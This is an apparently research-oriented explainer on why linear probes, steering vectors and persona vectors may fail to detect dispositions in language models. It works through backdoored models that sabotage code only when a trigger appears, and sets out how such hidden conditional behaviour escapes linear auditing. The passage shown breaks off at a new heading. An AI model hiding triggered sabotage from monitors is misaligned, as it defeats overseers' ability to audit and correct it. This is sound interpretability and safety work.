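# Behavioural dispositions that linear direction methods may miss in language models

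## What it means to look for a disposition as a direction

Linear direction methods study language models using fixed vectors in the space of their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text. To find out whether a model is inclined to flatter its users, for example, a researcher looks for one vector that represents flattery and measures how far the model's activations extend along it. The researcher may also add the vector to the activations to see whether the model flatters more. These methods take little compute and don't change the model's weights. Researchers use them to audit models, monitor them in operation and screen training data. The assumption behind the methods is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared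 with 11 in 2023.

A method of this kind misses dispositions that break its underlying assumption. This may hardly matter for many everyday traits, but it matters a good deal for the tendencies a safety auditor most wants to catch. For example, a model might write sound code in every test but sabotage it when the prompt mentions a particular year.

### Dispositions and activations

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if somebody did. For a language model, the circumstances are features of the input, so a disposition has the form "if the input meets condition C, the model will probably produce behaviour B". Researchers who study model personas use the word in much this sense. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026)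 treats a persona as a "behavioral disposition" and defines each one with a description in ordinary language and a rubric for scoring responses.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Apart from the weights, it depends only on the text that the model has read so far. The weights are like a program's source code, which always contains its "if" statements, and the activations are like a log of a single run, which shows only the branch that the run took. Two models could answer alike on every prompt that lacks the year, even though only one of them sabotages code when the year appears. The definition of a disposition doesn't require their activations on a prompt without the year to differ in any way that an auditor could recognise.

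Activations can nonetheless carry some information about what a model would do next. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told a model to play one of 275 roles and asked it an innocuous question. They measured how close the activations in its answer were to those of the model's ordinary assistant character, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further the activations were from the assistant character, the more often the model went along with the harmful question, though the correlations were moderate (0.39 to 0.52). But the role instruction was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so part of the relevant circumstances was already present when the activations were measured. The measure was also coarse, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant character, but only the demon role led to a high rate of harm.

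### Reading and writing along a direction

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at a given layer therefore equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Nadaf, 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*), so a response of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors.

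A direction is a fixed vector taken to stand for a concept or trait. In a simplified example with three coordinates, suppose the activation at some token is (3, 7, 4) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for flattery. To read the activation along v, we multiply matching coordinates and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 + 0 × 4 = 7.4.

A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations by such a weighted sum. A researcher fits the weights and a cut-off on examples with known labels. With v as the weights and a cut-off of 6, the probe flags this activation as flattery.

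Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation that a probe would read, while the model runs. For example, adding 5v, which is (3, 4, 0), turns the activation (3, 7, 4) into (6, 11, 4) and raises the probe's reading from 7.4 to 12.4. The later layers then process the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the output becomes more flattering.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained without labels or a preselected trait. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is an SAE feature. In the toy case, the dictionary might hold five directions, including v and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The network could then rebuild (3, 7, 4) exactly as 5 times v plus 5 times (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the other three features at zero. The strength of v is 5 here, compared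 with 7.4 from the weighted sum, because the two active directions overlap and the weighted sum included some of the second. In practice, the dictionary commonly has several times as many entries as the vector has dimensions, and someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

### How researchers extract a persona vector

The most widely used method for turning the name of a trait into a direction comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a contrastive direction, calculated as the mean activation on examples that show a trait minus the mean on examples that do not. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) outlines the procedure, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues,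 2026) gives the numbers used in the original version.

1. The researcher names the trait and describes it in a phrase, for example "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery".
2. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes forty questions that give the trait room to show, half for extraction and half for later tests. For "evil", one such question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
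3. The model under study answers each extraction question under each system prompt, ten times over. That makes 1,000 responses on the encouraging side and as many on the discouraging side.
4. A second model acts as judge. It scores how strongly each response expresses the trait, and the researcher keeps only the responses whose score matches the prompt that produced them.
5. For every response that survives, the researcher averages the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of the response.
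6. The researcher averages these vectors within each group and subtracts one group mean from the other.

If the toy model's activations average (4, 8, 4) over flattering responses and (1, 4, 4) over the others, the difference is (3, 4, 0), which points along v. The third coordinate cancels because it is the same in both averages.

The judge in step 4 filters out responses in which the model declines the part. Kocielnik and colleagues left it out of a simplified version of the recipe, so responses such as "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences" went into the mean along with the rest. *SYNC*, a method for choosing the layers at which to steer several personas, still used the averaging in step 5 to extract its vectors in November 2026. According to *SYNC* (2026), a persona belongs to a response as a whole and not to any single token, so the average over the response is the natural summary.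 In the Llama example, averaging replaces 3,200 vectors with one and discards all information about the order in which the response unfolded.

Lu and colleagues applied the recipe to three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and the target model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The judge sorted these into full role-play, partial role-play and none. A role received a vector only if at least ten responses fell into either the full or the partial group. The researchers took the vectors from the model's middle layer and compared each role with the average over all roles instead of with an opposed prompt. They then repeated the pipeline with 240 traits. For both roles and traits, a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation among the vectors. The main one separated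 assistant-like traits (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter.

The recipe does not yield a working vector for every trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) audited two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 53 traits from clinical conversation, teaching, agentic work and general style. They extracted a vector for each trait, added it at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and had a judge score the results from 0 to 100. They counted a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if neither held or if the procedure produced no usable signal. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and 1 intractable, while gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and 5. The remaining trait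 for gpt-oss-20b, "evil", was unclassified because the model refused to write any responses under a system prompt containing the word, which left nothing to average.

These results support the method, and so does work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. They followed the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training and could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from those early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. But all this evidence concerns traits that a model displays when told to. The system prompt creates the circumstances for the behaviour, the judge confirms that it occurred, and the vector summarises activations recorded during it. If a model has a tendency that no encouraging prompt brings out, the positive group in step 4 will be empty or will contain some other behaviour that passes for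 the trait.

### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The popular form of the linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues divide this into three statements, following earlier work by Park and colleagues.

- A concept is stored along a line. The step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "man" to "woman" are, up to scale, the same step in activation space.
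- A weighted sum can read the concept, which is to say that a linear probe works.
- Adding the vector changes behaviour, so steering works.

Park and colleagues showed that a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths unifies these three claims, but their theory covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its vector into a prediction of the next token. Persona vectors usually come from the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues therefore ask anyone claiming linearity to name the model, layer, concept and set of inputs for which the claim is supposed to hold, and to say whether the model also uses the representation or merely forms it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

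In experiments, steering a model and decoding information from it do not always succeed together. Nadaf tested function vectors, which are mean-difference directions that capture a small task such as giving the antonym of a word, on twelve tasks and six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering produced the right answer even though the model's own output matrix, applied to the intermediate layers, could not decode that answer at any depth. In 3 combinations, the answer was decodable but steering failed. A small nonlinear decoder recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The output matrix is only one fixed way of reading a vector, so its failure is weaker evidence than the failure of a purpose-built probe would be. But the result does show that a vector that steers a model may not be readable. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the reverse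 gap for the errors of medical language models, where information that a decoder could find did not enable a fixed steering vector to correct the error.

For dispositions, the most telling distinction is between what a model reports about itself and what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and added them to four open models, which then filled in personality questionnaires and played two gambling-style tasks taken from psychology. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking character, including a simplified persona vector, shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted play in none of the 40 combinations involving a task. Directions built from the model's own choices in a task shifted play in all 16 combinations and barely changed the questionnaire answers. They kept only 7% of their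 effect when the researchers applied them to the other task. The study covers one trait and models of seven or eight billion parameters, so it would be rash to generalise the figures. Still, a vector that is named after a trait and visibly changes how a model talks may have little to do with the model's disposition, which concerns how it acts.

Lee and colleagues insist that researchers name the inputs, and this matters for conditional behaviour. A claim that some direction captures a model's tendency to sabotage code holds, at best, for the kind of prompts used to test it. If none of those prompts met condition C, the claim covers only the model's ordinary work.

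### How a disposition could escape

There are four routes by which a disposition could slip past these tools.

The model may encode the relevant information nonlinearly. Suppose a behaviour occurs when one coordinate is far from zero, equally often at +5 and −5. The coordinate's mean over these cases is zero, the same as when the behaviour is absent, and no cut-off on a weighted sum separates the two groups.

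A direction may represent different things in different contexts. For example, a vector extracted from lies told to a user might also activate when the model writes dialogue for a villain, but not when the model misreports its own work.

A trigger is the feature of the input that switches on a conditional behaviour, such as the year in the sabotage example. If a developer or attacker has trained the model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present, researchers call it a backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the model may compute nothing that resembles the behaviour.

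A disposition may consist of many small contributions spread across the tokens of a long response and the layers of the network. In that case, a tool that reads one layer detects only a fraction of it, and a tool that averages over all tokens blurs the contributions together.

The routes describe mechanisms, but an auditor sees a reading that shows nothing. This can happen in three cases, and each calls for a different response.

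In one case the disposition has no linear encoding at all. More searching with linear tools is then wasted effort, whatever the prompts.

In another case, a linear encoding exists, but nobody looked for it or somebody looked for it under the wrong description. Lee and colleagues recount the classic example, a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear encoding. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Another example is the "evil" vector that the standard procedure failed to extract from gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a fine-tuned variant of the model (a copy with some further training) and added it to the original, which then showed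 the trait, with refusals remaining only in its written reasoning. The direction was already usable in the original model, but the standard procedure had lacked the examples to find it.

In the remaining case, the encoding is linear but appears only when the trigger is present. An auditor who has the right vector and reads the right layer may still find no signal on any test prompt if none of them contains the trigger.

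An auditor who knows the trigger can tell these cases apart by running the model on matched prompts with and without it and fitting a probe to the difference. If a nonlinear classifier separates sabotage from honest work but no linear probe does, the encoding is not linear. If a linear probe succeeds, the auditor can apply its direction to the ordinary prompts and compare the reading with that of a model known to lack the behaviour. A raised reading means that the encoding was already present without the trigger, while a normal reading means that it forms only with the trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot make these comparisons, and a model with no such disposition would give the same flat reading.

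## What a difference of averages can and cannot recover

With h for the activation, the contrastive direction is

v = mean(h given trait) − mean(h given no trait).

If activations with a trait and activations without it have the same average, the difference v is zero, however much the two groups differ in other respects. Researchers also estimate v from a limited number of samples, so noise can hide a real difference between the averages.

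### The equal-means theorem

When v is zero, a better linear method won't help. In *LEACE*, a paper about erasing concepts from a model's activations, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. For a trait that is either present or absent, this means v = 0.

A linear classifier gives each activation a score w·h + b, where w·h is a weighted sum of the coordinates and b is a constant. A constant guess has w = 0, so every input gets the score b. Training compares classifiers by their average loss, a penalty for scores that disagree with the labels. The theorem holds for any convex loss, meaning that the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting probes, is convex.

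When the class means are equal, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, provided the loss is convex. If we replace every activation with the mean of its class, the score of each class mean is the mean of that class's scores, because scoring is linear. Since the loss is convex, this replacement does not raise the average loss. But the class means are equal, so every input now gets the same score, as it would with a constant guess.

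The converse follows from the slope of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to w at the best constant guess. If a share p of the examples has the trait, this slope is −p(1 − p)v, so unless v is zero, a small step along v lowers the loss and beats the constant guess. A logistic probe (a linear probe fitted with cross-entropy) that starts from the constant guess therefore takes its first training step along the contrastive direction. Later steps can improve on v, for instance by discounting noisy coordinates, but if v is exactly zero, training never leaves the constant guess.

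The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the earlier example, the behaviour occurs when one coordinate is at +5 or −5 but not when it is at 0, and both groups have a mean of zero. A cut-off at 2.5 still labels all the harmless cases and half the harmful ones correctly, which gives 75% accuracy if the groups are the same size.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 50% for every weighted sum. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, suppose a coordinate is +1 in nine out of ten cases with the trait, −9 in the tenth, and 0 in all cases without it. Both averages are zero, but the coordinate ranks a random case with the trait above a random case without it 90% of the time. A fully fitted logistic probe would miss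 this because its best weight is zero, so it gives every case the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 50% on the data used to fit it. An auditor who gets 50% from a standard probe therefore has not ruled out that some other weighted sum detects the trait.

### A behaviour that depends on a combination

Conditional behaviour can naturally produce equal means. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates. The first, a, is +1 if the topic is finance and −1 if it is medicine. The second, t, is +1 if the prompt contains a certain cue and −1 if it does not. The model misbehaves when a and t differ, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) condition.

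| Topic a | Cue t | Misbehaves? | Product a × t |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the mean of (a, t) is (0, 0) for the misbehaving cases and also for the others. The contrastive direction is therefore zero and, by the theorem, no linear probe beats a constant guess. A straight line can still separate one of the four corners from the other three and label three of the four cases correctly, so a probe needs more than 75% accuracy to show that it reads an exclusive-or.

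The model in this example encodes both the topic and the cue linearly. Among the finance prompts, the contrastive direction is (0, −2), because the model misbehaves when the cue is missing. Among the medical prompts, it is (0, 2). These directions cancel only when the prompts are pooled, so an auditor who sorted them by topic would find a usable direction in each half. He et al. found a similar effect in chest X-rays. They used the LEACE method to equalise the average embeddings (vectors computed by an image model) of patients with and without a chest tube, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

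If the topics are unbalanced, the difference of averages gives a misleading direction. With 80% finance prompts and the cue in half of each topic, v is (0, −1.2). Adding v pushes the model towards misbehaviour on finance prompts and away from it on medical ones, so it has the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on the fifth of prompts that are medical.

If the model also computes the product and stores it as a third coordinate, so that h = (a, t, a × t), the means become (0, 0, −1) with misbehaviour and (0, 0, 1) without it. Then v is (0, 0, −2), and a probe that reads the third coordinate makes no mistakes. The behaviour is the same as before, so whether a linear method can find it depends on whether the model stores the product.

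### Whether models store such combinations

Rohin Shah suggested that models which encode two features linearly often encode their exclusive-or linearly too, even without an obvious use for it. Marks (2024) found the idea "absolutely bonkers" and set out to refute it with tests described in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

The test used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and recorded activations at the final full stop in layer 14 of Llama-2-13B. The combination of interest was whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent this, yet linear probes read it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, as they did for every other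 pair that Marks tried. Marks then subtracted the mean from the activations for negated and unnegated statements separately, so that both groups had the same mean. Linear probes could no longer read the presence of "not", as the theorem requires, but they could still read the combination.

Marks also shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of the network's statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but did no better than the 75% baseline on the combination. The trained computation, and not just the large number of dimensions, must therefore make the combination detectable. The combination was less prominent than its ingredients, which showed up in the first and third principal components (the directions of greatest variation), while the combination showed up only from about the sixth.

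The replies contain several explanations. One is interference between the features. If the same attention heads help to write both, the vector written for one will differ slightly depending on whether the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Another is that the exclusive-or is a by-product of other computations. With features coded as 0 and 1, a XOR t equals a + t − 2(a AND t), so a model that stores "both are present" for some useful purpose also makes the exclusive-or linearly readable. A commenter who ran artificial data through random networks found that the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

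The finding may not be general. One reader, working with a different model, combined the "Alice" label with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on the combination, no better than the baseline. The reader called this result preliminary. Another commenter also proved that n binary features need at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions if the exclusive-or of every subset of them is to be linearly readable. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, this is therefore possible for at most about 24 features. Shah thought that models probably represent many combinations of two features but few larger ones.

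Stored products help an auditor who has examples with and without the cue but, as Marks noted, can hurt one who has only examples without it. In the three-coordinate model, suppose an auditor wants a direction for the topic a, and the cue is absent from all the data (t = −1). Then a × t is always the opposite of a, and the estimated direction is (2, 0, −2). When the cue appears, the contributions of the first and third coordinates cancel, so the reading is zero for both topics. The problem shrinks if the third coordinate is smaller. If it is 0.3 times the product, the direction is (2, 0, −0.6), and the readings with the cue are 1.82 and −1.82, which still separate the topics. This may partly explain why probes often carry over to new kinds of text.

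### A rare behaviour lost in the noise

A contrastive direction can also fail when the encoding is perfectly linear. Suppose that a trait shifts the activation by 5 units along a fixed direction u, where a unit is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. A probe along u would rarely make a mistake. The activation has 4,096 coordinates with equal and independent noise, and the auditor collects 200 positive and 200 negative responses. But the prompts meant to encourage the trait rarely work, and it appears in only 4 of the 200 positive responses (2%).

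Averaging over the positive side reduces the shift from 5 to 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The difference between two means of 200 samples has a noise of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 in each coordinate. This equals the shift along u, but the noise is present in all 4,096 coordinates, so its total length is √4,096 × 0.1 = 6.4. The cosine between the estimated vector and u (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is therefore about 0.1/6.4, or 0.016. A vector chosen at random would typically have a cosine of about the same size with u.

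The persona vector procedure addresses this problem by using a judge to discard responses that don't show the requested trait. After filtering, the positive group has the full shift of 5. The four remaining responses are too few for a good estimate, but the cosine still rises to about 0.15. To reach a cosine of 0.5, the auditor would need about 2,800 responses per side, of which 56 on the positive side would survive the filter. Without the filter, the auditor would need about 273,000 per side. Real activations do not have equal and independent noise, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

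Filtering can help only if some responses show the behaviour. If the prompts never elicit it, as with "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, sampling more responses of the same kind does not help. The positive group may still contain responses, because judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 2% of ordinary responses. If the true rate of the behaviour is also 2%, about half the surviving responses are false positives, and the shift falls to about 2.5. If the true rate is zero, all of them are false positives, and the auditor obtains a vector for whatever misled the judge. That vector may be stable and may even steer the model towards more such responses, which the judge will again score as the trait.

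### Steering reliability across behaviours

The broadest evidence on how often contrastive directions fail in practice comes from collections of multiple-choice questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions per behaviour. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Researchers append each answer in turn, record the activation at the answer token, and average the differences between the two activations across questions. They then add this average to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and measure how far its preference moves towards the answer that matches the behaviour.

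Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects, but the effects on individual questions varied widely. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions. Some datasets, including the one on short-sightedness, had two separate clusters of responses. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seems to come largely from the datasets or the behaviours themselves.

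Part of the spread arose because a vector's effect often depended on whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had balanced these options in the extraction data, so the vector did not simply represent the letter A. The model was easier to steer towards some tokens than others, and the easier tokens differed between datasets. This explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

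Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric explanation for these failures in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For 36 of the behaviours, they extracted vectors from Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven prompt formats, using 250 pairs for extraction and 500 questions for testing. All seven formats had a positive effect on average, but steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. No format was clearly the best, even though the vectors that different formats produced for the same behaviour had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

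Two measures predicted which behaviours would steer badly. The first is how well the difference vectors agree, calculated as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall mean difference. The second is how well the classes separate along v, calculated as the gap between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class. Steering had smaller effects and more reversals for behaviours with low agreement and overlapping classes.

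Braun's (2025) longer thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the individual differences were on average about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences all have about the same length, their average cosine with the mean is about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. The parts of the differences that don't lie along the mean cancel in the averaging, as the finance and medical directions did in the exclusive-or example.

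Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the encoding is nonlinear. If every positive sample in the noise example has the full shift of 5 along u, the difference between one positive and one negative activation still contains noise of length about 90, so its cosine with u is only about 0.06. The individual differences therefore hardly agree, even though the classes are almost perfectly separable along u. Separation along v is more informative than agreement, provided there are enough samples to estimate v well.

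High agreement among difference vectors can also be misleading. When Braun added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the difference vectors agreed much more closely, and for some formats ten pairs were enough for a nearly stable vector. However, the vectors did not steer the model more reliably. A likely explanation is that the instructions contribute the same difference to every pair, whatever the model goes on to do, so a stable vector may mostly represent the instruction. This is also a concern for persona vectors, because that procedure relies on opposed instructions too.

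These studies cover multiple-choice answers from fairly old and small models, and Braun and colleagues say their results may not carry over to other formats. Each answer is one token, so it cannot show a behaviour that unfolds over a long response.

### Dose-response classes in the 53-trait audit

Zeng and colleagues sorted traits into natural (strong without steering), steerable and intractable. Their audit used free-form responses and newer models, and its results varied a good deal between domains.

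| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and disposition | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (plus "evil", unclassified) |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic work | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Hyperbole gained the most in both models, while agentic traits such as "collaborative" and "goal-oriented" barely changed. In the clinical domain, a psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven traits as desirable. Six of these were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was in the natural class.

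A natural trait's failure to respond to steering is not evidence that it is encoded nonlinearly. A score that starts above 70 out of 100 has little room to rise, and the audit included no systematic attempt to steer traits downwards. The audit's classes mostly reflect how much room each score had to rise. Zeng and colleagues found that a quick screen based almost entirely on the unsteered score reproduced the full result for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The boundary between steerable and intractable also depends on the chosen threshold, since changing the required gain from 10 points to 5 or 15 changed the class of up to 10 traits per model.

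The scores again vary widely around their averages. The "evil" vector that the researchers transferred into gpt-oss-20b produced a mean score of 61.6 with a standard deviation of 44.4, close to the maximum of about 49 that is possible with that mean on a scale from 0 to 100. Most responses must therefore have scored near one end of the scale or the other, so the vector seems to have switched the behaviour on in some responses and left others almost unchanged.

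The researchers also added vectors for two traits at once to Qwen3-8B, for all 171 pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. This should not happen if traits are independent directions with additive effects. But both vectors were added at full strength, so they disturbed the model more than one vector would, and that alone may have spoiled the responses. The audit did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

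### Nonlinear encodings and duller causes

An auditor cannot tell an exclusive-or from a rare behaviour by looking at the difference of averages, because in both cases the vector is almost entirely noise. In the example with 200 samples per side, its length is about 6.4 whether the true difference between the means is 0.1 or zero. The auditor could shuffle the labels and recompute the vector many times to estimate how long a pure noise vector tends to be, but this would not explain why the real vector is not longer.

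Better labels and more samples distinguish a diluted direction from directions that cancel. If the auditor can identify the responses that really show the behaviour, collecting more of them reveals a diluted direction. If the behaviour depends on an exclusive-or whose product the model doesn't store, the pooled vector stays at zero however good the labels are. Sorting the samples by topic, answer letter or another suspected condition then shows whether several linear directions were cancelling. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that they may have failed to steer some behaviours because one label covered several behaviours that the model treats separately. They also mention poor data and the lack of a linear encoding as possible explanations, and their steering results are consistent with all three.

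Braun attributes unreliable steering to nonlinear encodings. A failed steering vector is weak evidence for this, because adding a constant vector is a cruder operation than reading with a probe. In the thesis, fitted linear classifiers separated the two classes even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. This is little evidence against nonlinearity, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more coordinates than samples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A comparison of linear and nonlinear classifiers is informative only on held-out samples, with ample data and with the suspected conditions separated.

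## Whether language models encode anything nonlinearly

When a linear method fails, the encoding may be nonlinear, but researchers use "nonlinear" to mean several different things. They also disagree about how much the linear representation hypothesis implies. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

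The survey's counterexamples to linear representation include days of the week, numbers in addition problems and the positions of tokens in a sequence, none of which is a behavioural trait. The survey describes sycophancy, refusal and hallucination as linearly represented, at least in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Nonlinear cases are also most common in the last layer, while persona vectors usually come from the middle layers, where linear probing and steering tend to work best.

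### Concepts that need several dimensions

Language models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when they add days or months. Latitude and longitude also take up two dimensions, but they are two features that can vary separately. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together.

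Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The contrastive direction for Monday against the other days is (1.17, 0). Readings along the first axis are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, but Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading. The direction works less well for steering, since adding it to Thursday gives (0.27, 0.43), a point inside the circle whose nearest day is Tuesday. There is no contrastive direction for "one day later", because moving forward a day is a rotation and leaves the mean activation over the week unchanged.

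A disposition could depend on such a circle. For example, a model might sabotage code only in January and July, which lie opposite each other on the circle of months. The positions of these two months average to the centre of the circle, and so do those of the other ten, so a logistic probe fitted to detect sabotage gives every month the same score if the model stores only the circle. A different weighted sum of the coordinates could flag one of the two months, but any cut-off that flags both also flags some of the others. Separate probes for January and July would each work, and so would a simple nonlinear classifier given both coordinates.

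Engels and colleagues accept that the circles they found are linear in one sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. An auditor can therefore read a circle by using several directions together, if they know which ones.

### Concepts coded by magnitude

A network can also store several items along the same direction at different scales. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found this in gated recurrent units (GRUs), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. GRUs are small networks that read a sequence one token at a time and store their memory of it in a single vector. These networks had to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

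To find out how the networks stored the symbols, the researchers altered the part of the vector they thought encoded a given position and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They tried two linear schemes, one with a separate subspace for each symbol's position and one with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and a third scheme based on magnitude.

| Size of the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
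|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude scheme worked. Each symbol has one direction, which the network adds with a magnitude that depends on the symbol's position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, receives that symbol back as its next input, subtracts it, and can then read the next largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

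A version with one coordinate shows the effect on linear methods. Let symbol A be +1 and symbol B −1, and let the network store the first symbol at full strength and the second at a tenth of it. The four possible sequences then have the values −1.1 (BB), −0.9 (BA), 0.9 (AB) and 1.1 (AA). The sign gives the first symbol, but no single cut-off separates the values by second symbol, because they alternate between B and A. The contrastive direction for the second symbol is 0.2, which points the same way as the direction for the first. Steering more strongly along it can therefore change a different symbol instead of producing more of the same effect. Adding 0.2 to BB turns it into BA, but adding 2 turns it into AB.

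Nonlinear probes can also fail to read magnitude codes. For the networks of size 64, Csordás and colleagues trained an ordinary nonlinear probe to read the whole sequence at once, and it failed, as did the linear probe. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in language models. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and their larger GRUs had room for linear codes and used them. A small GRU has to distinguish nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position in 64 dimensions, which puts it under pressure to save space. The researchers suspect that language models face similar pressure, because they handle a very large number of features in a fairly small residual stream. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens through its attention heads, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. The onion code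 also suits only material that the network recalls in a fixed order, and there is no obvious reason a disposition would have to be recalled that way.

### Concepts that only a nonlinear function can read

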